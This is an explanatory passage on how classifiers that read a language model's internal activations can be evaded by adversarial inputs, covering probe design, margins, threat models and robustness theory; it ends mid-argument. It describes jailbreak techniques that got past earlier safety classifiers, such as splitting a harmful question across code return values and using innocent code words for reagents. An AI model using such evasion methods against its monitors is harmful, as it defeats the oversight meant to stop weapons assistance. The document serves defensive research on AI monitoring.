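# Adversarial robustness of classifiers that read a language model's internal activations

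## Classifiers that read a language model's activations, and attacks on them

An activation classifier is a small program that labels a language model's inputs or replies using the model's activations (the numbers inside it) instead of the text. The most common kind is the probe, a classifier, often linear, that developers train on a model's activations without changing the model. Developers use probes mainly to catch harmful requests, such as those for help with making chemical weapons or carrying out a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic built into a safeguard for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

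People who want the harmful answer have a reason to evade the probe. Adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs chosen to make a classifier err, has a decade of results on such attacks and defenses against them, mostly for images. An image classifier and a probe both draw a boundary through a space with thousands of dimensions, but the attacker's access to that space and goals differ considerably between the two cases.

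### From text to a point in thousands of dimensions

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models use byte-level byte-pair encoding. This method starts with a list of the 256 possible bytes, then repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text and adds it to the list as a new token, until the list is long enough. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 151,643 regular tokens for these models.

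Each token number then picks out one vector from a table, the token's embedding. In Qwen2.5-7B, the family's 7-billion-parameter member, that vector has 3,584 entries, and the token keeps a vector of this length all the way through the model's 28 layers (*Reviser* (2026), a paper on text generation, lists both figures). A layer does two things. Its attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and its feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites what was there. Each adds its result to the running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. After layer ℓ it is simply a sum:

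h = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of layer ℓ

The word "bomb" therefore enters the model as the same vector in "bath bomb" and in "pipe bomb", and the attention steps then make the two vectors different by adding context from the surrounding words. The vector at the last token of a prompt can carry information about everything before it.

An activation is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, it is a list of 3,584 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where "close" and "far" have their ordinary geometrical meaning. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 2,800 such points, or about ten million numbers. The length of the vector, called the model's width d, varies between models. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam,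 Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) lists widths from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 5,120 for Mistral Small 3. In the largest models, according to Elhage and colleagues, the width can reach tens of thousands.

### What a probe calculates

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The probe flags an input if its score exceeds a threshold. For one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier consists of 3,584 weights, the constant b and the threshold. Builders usually train it with logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability of harm using the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels on a set of example prompts as closely as possible. The points whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary, a flat surface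 at right angles to w.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a stable linear direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models from four architectural families, found with only 100 labelled examples of each class. Saglam and colleagues likewise found that harmless, harmful and adversarially framed prompts form separate clusters in safety-trained models. Such findings need to be tested on prompts not used in training, because in 3,584 dimensions a flat surface can split almost any 200 points, however they are labelled. The *Harmful Intent* result held up on such prompts in three benchmarks. Saglam and colleagues excluded two topic categories because of the same problem, since each had fewer than 4,000 samples, below the number of activation dimensions in some of the models.

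A non-linear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. The simplest version multiplies the activation by a matrix, sets every negative entry of the result to zero, and then takes a weighted sum. Its boundary can bend, so it can separate a cluster of harmful points from harmless points on all sides, which a flat boundary cannot do. Non-linear probes also have more parameters to train. The ones in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million, still under 0.2% of the number in Llama 3.1 8B, the model they monitor.

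A multi-layer probe also computes a weighted sum, but over the concatenated activations of several layers. For all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the input is 100,352 numbers. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on different numbers of layers in Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to extract information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe on all layers missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and every version with fewer layers did worse. However, the exchanges were recorded beforehand, so no attacker had adapted to the probe being tested.

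This gives a score for one token. Inputs have many tokens, so a classifier has to combine their scores, and designs differ in whether they use an average, a maximum or a learned weighting.

### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can miss a harmful input or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Both depend on the score threshold for flagging an input. Suppose a probe gives four harmful prompts the scores 4.1, 3.0, 2.2 and 0.9, and five harmless prompts the scores 2.5, 0.4, −0.3, −1.2 and −2.0.

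| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 2.0 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.0 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Researchers often report a single number that does not depend on the threshold, usually the AUROC, which is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

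This probe has an AUROC of 0.90, but it misses half of the harmful prompts when its threshold is set to allow no false alarms. *Harmful Intent* also warns that AUROC can hide poor performance at low false positive rates. Those are the rates that matter in use. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for their comparisons so that each classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that rate, a service with a million harmless exchanges a day would wrongly flag a thousand of them.

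A false positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs are used to measure it. The probes tested in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another. Raising the threshold to reduce false positives also makes it easier for an attacker to evade the probe, so a claim about robustness means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

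### Why read activations at all

The main reason to use a probe is that it costs less than having a second language model read and judge every conversation. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost. A probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation linear probes and separate classifiers need. A linear probe uses one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads, so a probe on all L layers of a model of width d needs 2Ld operations per token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they take L = 46 and d = 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier has to run its own forward pass, which needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, excluding the attention computation that grows with the length of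 the text. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 4B, that is about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many as the probe needs.

The layer count and width in that calculation appear to be wrong. The printout of Gemma 3 27B's architecture in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), a post on Google's developer blog, shows 62 layers and a width of 5,376. With those figures, the probe needs about 667,000 operations. The separate classifier needs about 7.8 billion, based on the parameter counts in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which are 3,209 million plus 675 million for the embedding table. The ratio falls to around 12,000, but the probe still needs almost no computation compared with a second language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* claims an even larger computational saving of six orders of magnitude over medium-sized language-model monitors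 of comparable accuracy. An outsider who reaches the model only through a text interface can't use the probe, because it needs the activations.

Some developers also expect probes to be harder to fool. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's public summary of the work by Cunningham and colleagues, claims that an attacker can trick the model's final output but will find it much harder to manipulate its internal representations. The post reports no separate measurement of this. Kramár and colleagues say that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt. Two of the studies above, *Harmful Intent* and *Safety Beyond the Interface*, leave adversarial inputs to future work. Probes are known to save compute, but the claim that they are also more robust is still mostly a hypothesis.

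### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Research on image classifiers gives a reason for doubt. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) took test images that a network classified correctly and searched for small pixel changes that would most increase its error. They found that changes too slight for a person to notice could alter the network's answer arbitrarily, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including some with a different number of layers or different training data, so an attacker may not need access to the exact classifier to attack it.

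*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that largely linear behaviour, rather than non-linearity, makes neural networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. If this is right, it is a concern for probes, most of which are linear by design.

In symbols, an adversarial example is an input x̃ that the classifier gets wrong although it lies very close to an input x that it gets right. The difference δ = x̃ − x is the adversarial perturbation, and "very close" needs a measure of size. Two are in common use:

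- The l2 size is ordinary straight-line length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).
- The l∞ size (read "l-infinity") is the largest change to any single entry, max |δᵢ|.

The perturbation (0.3, −0.4) has an l2 size of 0.5 and an l∞ size of 0.4. The two sizes can differ much more in high dimensions. Changing every entry of a 3,584-dimensional vector by 0.01 gives an l∞ size of 0.01 but an l2 size of 0.01 × √3,584, about 0.6.

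The l∞ size suits images because limiting it keeps every pixel within a few shades of the original. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A rotation preserves the l2 size but can change the l∞ size. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees reduces its largest entry from 1 to about 0.71. The l2 size is therefore the more natural measure for the residual stream, but it is hard to interpret without the typical length of an activation at that layer. A perturbation of size 5 is half the length of a vector of length 10, but only 0.5% of the length of a vector of length 1,000.

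Limits on perturbation size also have a different purpose for activations than for images. For an image, the limit approximates what a person would fail to notice. Because nobody looks at activations, a limit on their perturbation has to reflect how far a given attacker can actually push the vector, which depends on the attacker's means of access.

### Three kinds of access

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, wants and can change. The last of these is the most important for activation classifiers.

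An attacker with text-only access, like any ordinary chatbot user, can influence the model's activations only by typing a prompt. Each token selects one vector from a fixed list, so the attacker cannot change an activation by an arbitrarily small amount and has to find words whose activations the classifier misclassifies. There are many combinations to try, since Qwen2.5's token list allows about 10^103 sequences of 20 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues describe two text attacks that got past an earlier generation of classifiers, which read text rather than activations. In one, the attacker splits a harmful question across the return values of functions in code and asks the model to reassemble it. In the other, the attacker has the model use innocent code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents.

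**Images or vectors.** Some models accept inputs that are not drawn from the token list. Ji explains that Gemma 3 shrinks or crops a picture to 896 by 896 pixels, and an encoder converts it into 256 vectors that enter the language model alongside those of the text. An attacker who supplies the picture can adjust about 2.4 million colour values in very fine steps, and so influence nearly 1.4 million numbers at the model's input. These conditions are much closer to those studied in the literature on attacking image classifiers. A system that stored documents as vectors and fed these straight into the model would allow the same kind of attack by anyone able to plant a document. Most retrieval systems insert the documents' text instead, so the attacker can change only text.

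An attacker who has the model's weights can run the model, retrain it or write any values into the residual stream. Someone who runs the model privately can leave the probe out, so this case matters mainly when somebody else does the monitoring, such as a company that downloads a tampered model and attaches its own probe. *Harmful Intent* tests a similar case, "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to stop them from refusing requests, and still finds the harmful direction. But those edits were made to remove refusals, not to evade a probe, so the result is little evidence about an attacker who sets out to hide from one.

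An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their access to the deployed system. Someone who can only send text to a hosted service may have a copy of the same open model, and can use it to work out which words will lower the classifier's score.

### The attacker's double task

An attack on an image classifier succeeds once the label flips. An attacker facing an activation classifier usually also wants a particular behaviour from the language model, so the same input has to produce that behaviour while keeping the classifier's score below the threshold. If the monitor runs while the model writes, as Cunningham and colleagues' does, the score has to stay low for the whole reply, because a single flag stops the attack.

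In their tests, an attack succeeds only if it evades the monitor and gets a harmful reply. A reply to one of their eight questions about weapons counts as harmful only if it meets at least half as many of the grading criteria as a reply from a model without safeguards. A prompt that evades the monitor but gets back vague or garbled chemistry therefore counts as a failed attack. The attack success rate for classifiers of this kind should likewise mean the share of attempts that both evade the classifier and obtain what the attacker wanted, because counting evasions alone will make a classifier look weaker than it is.

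Disguising a model's answers to evade a classifier can make them less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that break up the request and disguise the answer to Claude Opus 4, and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack left the model with little of its expertise. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that further searching would find disguises that reduce accuracy less. Both attacks were aimed at classifiers that read text.

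Whether evading a probe also degrades the model's answer depends on whether an attacker can hide the harmful meaning from the probe without hiding it from the model. This may be difficult, because the probe reads the same activations the model uses to compose its answer. But a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B reads only one direction in a 3,584-dimensional space, so an attacker who could move the activation only along that direction might evade the probe and barely disturb the model. *Harmful Intent* acknowledges that the direction a probe finds can separate the two classes without being the feature the model computes with.

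## Calculate how far a small change can move the score

A linear probe's weights determine how far a change of a given size in the activation can move the probe's score, so a builder can calculate the maximum shift before running any attacks. This is a worst case because it assumes the attacker can push the activation in any direction, which most attackers can't do, especially those who only type text.

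### The chosen direction and a random one

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the activation h. The score changes from w·h + b to w·(h + δ) + b, a difference of w·δ. This equals ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖ × cos θ, where ‖w‖ and ‖δ‖ are the l2 lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. Since cos θ lies between −1 and 1, a perturbation of length e moves the score by at most e·‖w‖. It moves the score by that full amount when it points in the same direction as w or in the opposite direction.

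Now let δ have the same length but a random direction. If we rotate the axes so that w lies along the first one, only the first entry of δ affects the score, which moves by ‖w‖·δ₁. The squares of the d entries add up to e², and they all have the same average because the direction is random, so each averages e²/d. The size of δ₁ is therefore typically about e/√d, and a random perturbation typically moves the score by about e·‖w‖/√d.

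The chosen direction moves the score √d times as far as a random one. That is 64 times at d = 4,096 and about 60 times for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions.

The same ratio determines the length an attacker needs. With a threshold t, the distance from an activation to the boundary, its margin, is |w·h + b − t| / ‖w‖. A chosen perturbation crosses the boundary at exactly that length, while a random one has to be roughly √d times as long. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this with explicit constants in *Robustness of classifiers*. They also showed that an attacker who controls only m randomly chosen directions, but combines them in the best way, needs about √(d/m) times the margin. In 4,096 dimensions, controlling 41 directions, or 1% of them, reduces the factor from 64 to 10. The directions a real attacker controls are not random, however, and may line up with w better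 or worse than random ones would.

Computing the margins of a set of stored activations takes a line or two of code. Multiplying all the weights by ten does not change the margins, because the score differences and ‖w‖ both grow tenfold, so small weights do not make a probe safer. Many builders divide each entry of the activation by its standard deviation before training. They then have to divide each weight by the same standard deviation before computing ‖w‖, or the margin is in the wrong units.

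Averaging over tokens helps only against an attacker who can change few of them. If a probe averages its scores over 100 tokens, changing one token's activation moves the average by a hundredth as much as it moves that token's score. An attacker who shifts all 100 activations by a distance e in the direction opposite w still lowers the average by e·‖w‖.

### A worked example with one strong direction

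Suppose that d = 4,096, w has length 1 and the threshold is 0. Harmful activations centre on +2 along w and harmless ones on −2, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe then labels 97.7% of each class correctly. A typical activation has length √(4,096 + 4), or about 64, and nearly all of that length comes from variation in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

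A step of length 2 against w moves a typical harmful activation from a score of +2 to the boundary, and a step of length 4 moves it to −2, the score of a typical harmless activation. The longer step is 6% of the activation's length, while two random activations from the same class are about 90 apart. A step of length 4 in a random direction changes the score by about 0.06. A random step would typically have to be about 128 long, twice the activation's length, to change the score by 2.

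| Dimensions d | Typical length of an activation | Step of 4 as a share of that length | Score change, chosen step of 4 | Typical score change, random step of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.2 | 49% | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 12% | 4 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 6% | 4 | 0.06 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 3% | 4 | 0.03 |

In this example, the distance to the boundary is 4 for any d, so extra dimensions do not bring the boundary closer, although the literature can suggest that they do. As d grows, the activation vector gets longer, which makes the same step look smaller by comparison. Random changes of a given size also move the score less, which makes the probe look more robust than it is.

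### Many weak features

Extra dimensions help the attacker when the limit applies to each entry separately, as it usually does for pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out this case. If no entry may change by more than ε, the best attack changes every entry by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n entries with an average absolute weight of m. This movement grows in proportion to n, while the l∞ size of the change stays at ε.

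"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the fast gradient sign method on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, which is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe. The classifier got 1.6% of the unaltered images wrong. When the attack could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, it got 99% wrong. For logistic regression, no other attack within that limit can move the score further.

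*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of data simple enough to work through the attack by hand. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other. A single entry gives the right class only 52% of the time. The average of all the entries also has a mean of ±0.05, but its standard deviation is only 1/64, or about 0.016. Its mean is therefore 3.2 standard deviations from zero, which gives an accuracy of about 99.9%. If an attacker shifts every entry by 0.1 towards the wrong class, a tenth of an entry's standard deviation, the two classes swap means and the classifier is wrong about 99.9% of the time.

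In l2 terms, this example is the same as the earlier one. The class means lie 0.1 × 64 = 6.4 apart, and the attacker's change has a length of 6.4, or 10% of the activation's length. Rotating the axes so that the first runs along (1, 1, …, 1) turns the 4,096 weak features into one strong feature with means at ±3.2. The rotation doesn't affect the noise, which is the same in every direction. A residual stream has no privileged axes, so whether a probe appears to rely on one strong feature or thousands of weak ones makes no difference to an l2 attacker.

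Tsipras and colleagues' full model has one more feature, which is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. A shift of 0.1 cannot reverse it, so a classifier that used it alone would be 95% accurate with or without an attack. Ordinary training instead produces a classifier that relies on the weak features, because they give more than 99% accuracy when there is no attack. In this model, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is at most 19% accurate under attack. The impossibility theorems address whether real data impose such a limit.

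### Accurate, stable under noise and easy to attack

A classifier can pass every test on ordinary and noisy inputs and still fall to a tiny chosen change. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that these properties go together in high dimensions. In their basic model each class occupies a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The centres lie 2ε apart, and the classifier is a flat boundary halfway between them. Within its ball a class may follow any distribution whose density nowhere exceeds A times that of an even spread. Then:

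- The classifier's accuracy is at least 1 − ½A(1 − ε²)^(n/2).
- For any δ from ε to 1 + ε, the share of points that some perturbation of length δ or less pushes into the wrong class is at least 1 − ½A(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2).
- For any δ above ε, a random perturbation of length up to δ leads to an error with a probability of at most A(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

Each bracketed number is slightly below 1, and raising it to a power in the thousands brings it close to 0. For n = 4,096, evenly spread data (A = 1) and ε = 0.1, the classifier errs on fewer than one point in a billion, but an attack of length 0.2 succeeds on all but one point in a billion. Random perturbations of length up to 0.5 cause an error at most once in about 9,000 tries. This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so almost every point is about ε from the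 boundary, on the correct side.

They also proved that the gradient of the loss points in the best direction of attack, and that a perturbation that pushes one point clearly across the boundary almost always works on other points of the same class. Both facts are easy to see for a linear probe, because the gradient of its score is w at every point. One fixed step lowers every score by the same amount, so an attacker who has found the step once can reuse it. In the example with means at ±2, subtracting 4 along w from every harmful activation gets 97.7% of them past the probe.

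Experiments on images show the same pattern, though less clearly. Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, each represented by 3,072 numbers. For the median pair, 90% of the test images were vulnerable to attack. They gave each vulnerable image 2,000 random perturbations and counted how often at least one changed the label.

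| Longest random perturbation, relative to the shortest successful attack found | Share of vulnerable test images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 41% |

For ResNet50, a standard network that takes 150,528 numbers per image as input, random perturbations ten times as long as the attack's changed the label of only 2.5% of vulnerable images.

The 41% is far more than a flat boundary would allow. If a point is at distance ε from a flat boundary, Sutton and colleagues' bound gives at most a ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2) chance that a random perturbation of length up to δ crosses it. With n = 3,072 dimensions and δ = 10ε, this is about one in ten million, so 2,000 tries should expose at most one image in 5,000. Either the networks' boundaries bend around the images, or the search overstated the distance to the boundary because it measured along a single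 gradient direction. Fawzi and colleagues found that their flat-boundary estimates closely matched results for image networks, which is some reason to suspect the search. Neither explanation can apply to a linear probe attacked at the layer it reads, since its boundary is flat and its margin is known exactly.

The stability under noise depends on having a margin. Sutton and colleagues also considered two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, so the classes are separable but have no gap between them. Random perturbations of a fixed length then change a fixed share of the labels, regardless of the number of dimensions. A noise test on a linear probe can therefore show that typical activations lie some distance from the boundary, but the margin formula gives that distance without sampling.

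Training on random noise also does little to protect a classifier from gradient attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a non-linear network on images of digits with a random change of ±ε to every pixel. It misclassified 86.2% of the examples from their gradient attack, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Random noise has an average dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so most noisy examples barely move the input in the direction that changes the score most.

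### Features that predict well and break easily

The worked examples take the class means as given. In practice, training determines which directions a probe relies on, and an attacker may be able to reverse some of them with a small change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers are vulnerable largely because they use patterns that really predict the label.

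In their definitions, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The label y is +1 or −1.

- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero.
- It is γ-robustly useful if the average of y·f(x + δ) is still at least γ after the attacker has picked the worst allowed δ for each input, for some γ above zero.
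- It is useful but non-robust if it passes the ordinary test and fails the one with an attacker for every γ from zero up.

Whether a feature counts as robust depends on what the attacker may do. The sum of the 4,096 weak entries, suitably scaled, has a usefulness of 0.95. If the attacker may shift each entry by up to 0.1, its usefulness falls to −0.95, so the feature is non-robust. If the limit is 0.02, its usefulness falls only to 0.57, so it is robust.

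To show that real classifiers use fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, changed the image very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled throughout, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right when the target classes had been chosen at random. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, and a network trained on the original data got 95.3%.

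The random version might let in a little of the ordinary, robust signal, because the perturbation can nudge robust features slightly towards the new label. To address this, the researchers ran a second version in which the old label determined the new one, so that every dog became, for instance, a cat. Any robust signal in the training set then trained the network towards the wrong class, but the network still scored 43.7% on ordinary images. The perturbations must therefore have carried information that holds for real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of some that do not.

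Their formal model has more direct consequences for probes. It assumes that two classes follow normal distributions with means +μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier is linear, with weight vector w = Σ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides by the variance, so a direction in which the data hardly vary can get a very large weight.

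An example with two directions shows the effect. Along A, the class means are ±2 and the standard deviation is 1. Along B, the means are ±0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Either direction alone gives 97.7% accuracy. The best combination has weights of 2 for A and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for B, and it is 99.8% accurate. But its boundary is only 0.4 from the class means, compared with 2 for a classifier that uses A alone, so an attacker can cross it with a change a fifth as large.

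Ilyas and colleagues prove that the extra loss an attacker can cause in this model, for a given total variance, is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. The unit-noise example was therefore favorable to the defender. Logistic regression will put weight on low-variance directions in a language model's activations if those directions carry any information about the label. A builder can check for this by comparing the probe's margins with those of a classifier whose weights are the difference between the two class means. In the example with A and B, the difference-of-means classifier is 97.8% accurate and has a margin of 2.

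### More features than dimensions

An attacker who controls the prompt but not the activation can't move the activation along w directly and must find content that does. Superposition is one explanation of why harmless-looking content might do this. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each feature, such as "this text mentions Paris", as a direction in activation space, and stores more features than the space has dimensions. Language models can produce far more place names than their residual streams have entries. A d-dimensional space fits at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with d. Storing features this way works as long as they are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

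Features interfere with each other because their directions overlap slightly. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in size, so increasing one feature slightly changes the reading of every other. Suppose that 64 unrelated features each overlap with the probe's direction by −1/64, and that a prompt increases each of them by 2. Together they lower the score by 64 × 2/64 = 2, which moves the typical harmful activation from the first example to the boundary. If the overlaps had random signs, they would mostly cancel and the score would move by about 0.25. The combined change to the activation has a length of about 16, compared with 2 for a step straight along w. Fawzi and colleagues' formula gives the same factor of 8 for 64 directions out of 4,096.

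According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), a network normally learns negative constants that suppress small spurious readings, which works as long as the total interference stays within limits. The mathematics that permits so many features guarantees their recovery only under random conditions, but an attacker can make the small contributions all point the same way. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in a small network, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition explains.

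Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using a task where the correct answer is known. The input is a list of numbers in k groups, many of them zero, and the correct label is the group with the largest sum. A small network compresses the list into m dimensions, where m is less than k, and then computes a score for each group. An attack counts only if it changes the network's answer without changing which group has the largest sum.

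The researchers found attacks using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the loss and shortens the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. They also derived the best attack from the geometry. To move an input from group i to group j, each entry should change in proportion to the product of its own direction with the difference between the two groups' directions. The attacks they found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about 0 for random perturbations. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the network is linear, and in any linear network the best attack follows the gradient, with or without superposition.

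Comparisons between networks are more informative. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as groups, it stored the groups at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Accuracy under attack fell steadily as they added groups while keeping the number of dimensions, m, fixed. When they forced one group's direction to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between other groups did not change that group's inputs.

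An independent replication of the toy experiments found the same trends using a stronger attack that had random starting points and five restarts. In five dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 97.3% with one group per dimension to 70.5% with two, 50.6% with three and 30.1% with four.

Superposition may also help explain why attacks transfer from one network to another. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting points. When the groups in the data varied independently, the networks arranged their directions differently, and only 18% of attacks on one worked on the other. That share was 94% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into similar arrangements.

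The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, froze it, and replaced its last layer with one that passed the ten classes through a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. Narrower bottlenecks lowered accuracy under attack and made attacks transfer more often. But the researchers had added the bottleneck themselves, and attacks made for the modified versions did not fool the original network. They also showed that a network can be vulnerable without superposition. A network trained to add numbers modulo P stored its features at right angles but was still open to attack, because its calculation depended on precise values of sines and cosines that small changes could disrupt. A probe can therefore still have a short margin when the features it reads don't overlap.

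### When the probe is not linear

For a non-linear probe, a small change δ moves the score by about g·δ, rather than exactly w·δ, where g is the gradient of the score at the current activation. This gradient differs from one activation to the next. If the probe has a hidden layer that sets negative entries to zero, g·δ is exact until the change switches a hidden unit on or off, which changes the gradient abruptly.

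The score can be easy to move even where its gradient is small. Let x be the position along some direction, and suppose the score is 3 − 10·max(0, x − 1). At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so the linear formula predicts that no step will change the score, but a step of 1.3 lowers it to 0. The gradient can also mislead when a linear probe outputs a probability. At a score of 10, the slope of 1/(1 + e^(−score)) is about 0.00005, although the score itself is as easy to move as it is anywhere else, so builders should calculate with the raw score. A safe limit on the change requires the largest gradient length anywhere the attacker can reach, and finding that is a certification problem.

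The linear approximation is often accurate enough for an attack to work. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images with a single gradient step, again with ε = 0.25, and a non-linear digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of them. They argue that designers keep networks close to linear because such networks are easier to train. They add that a non-linear classifier, unlike a linear one, can at least represent a function that stays constant around each training point.

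The √d ratio between random and chosen changes can also fail when the boundary is curved. Fawzi and colleagues prove that it holds if the curvature is slight enough, but their condition is strict. For random noise, the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side must have a radius of at least 5 × margin × d. With a margin of 2 and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 41,000, or about 640 times the length of a typical activation in the first worked example. The ratio can still hold when this condition isn't met, and the image networks they tested behaved roughly as the formula predicts.

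The ratio between the lengths of random and chosen steps is much smaller for a probe that encloses a cluster of harmful activations. Suppose the cluster has unit noise in each of 4,096 dimensions, so its members lie about 64 from its centre, and the probe flags everything within 66. A chosen step of length 2 straight outwards is enough to evade the probe. A random step is almost at right angles to the line from the centre, so by Pythagoras a step of length s moves the activation to about √(64² + s²) from the centre, which passes 66 when s is about 16. Random noise therefore has to be only 8 times as long as the chosen step, compared with 64 times for a flat boundary with the same margin. The chosen attack is no harder than it is against the flat boundary, but ordinary variation in the activations is a much greater threat.

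## Check whether a robust classifier can exist at all

Collecting more data, reading another layer or trying a non-linear design may not help a probe whose margins are too short. Theorems published since 2018 show that, for some kinds of data, every classifier that makes a few errors is easy to attack. Each theorem assumes something about how the data are distributed, and the probe's builder can check whether activations satisfy that assumption.

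### Why a few errors lie close to almost everything

The theorems rest on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional distributions to have almost all their mass close to any set that is not tiny. The argument is simplest for a standard Gaussian distribution, in which the d entries of a vector are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Call the set of points that a classifier gets wrong E, and suppose it holds a share α of the distribution. An attacker who can take a step of length r can turn any point within r of E into an error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson published in 1974, gives a minimum for the share of such points:

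share within r of E ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + r)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a one-dimensional standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The reasoning goes as follows:

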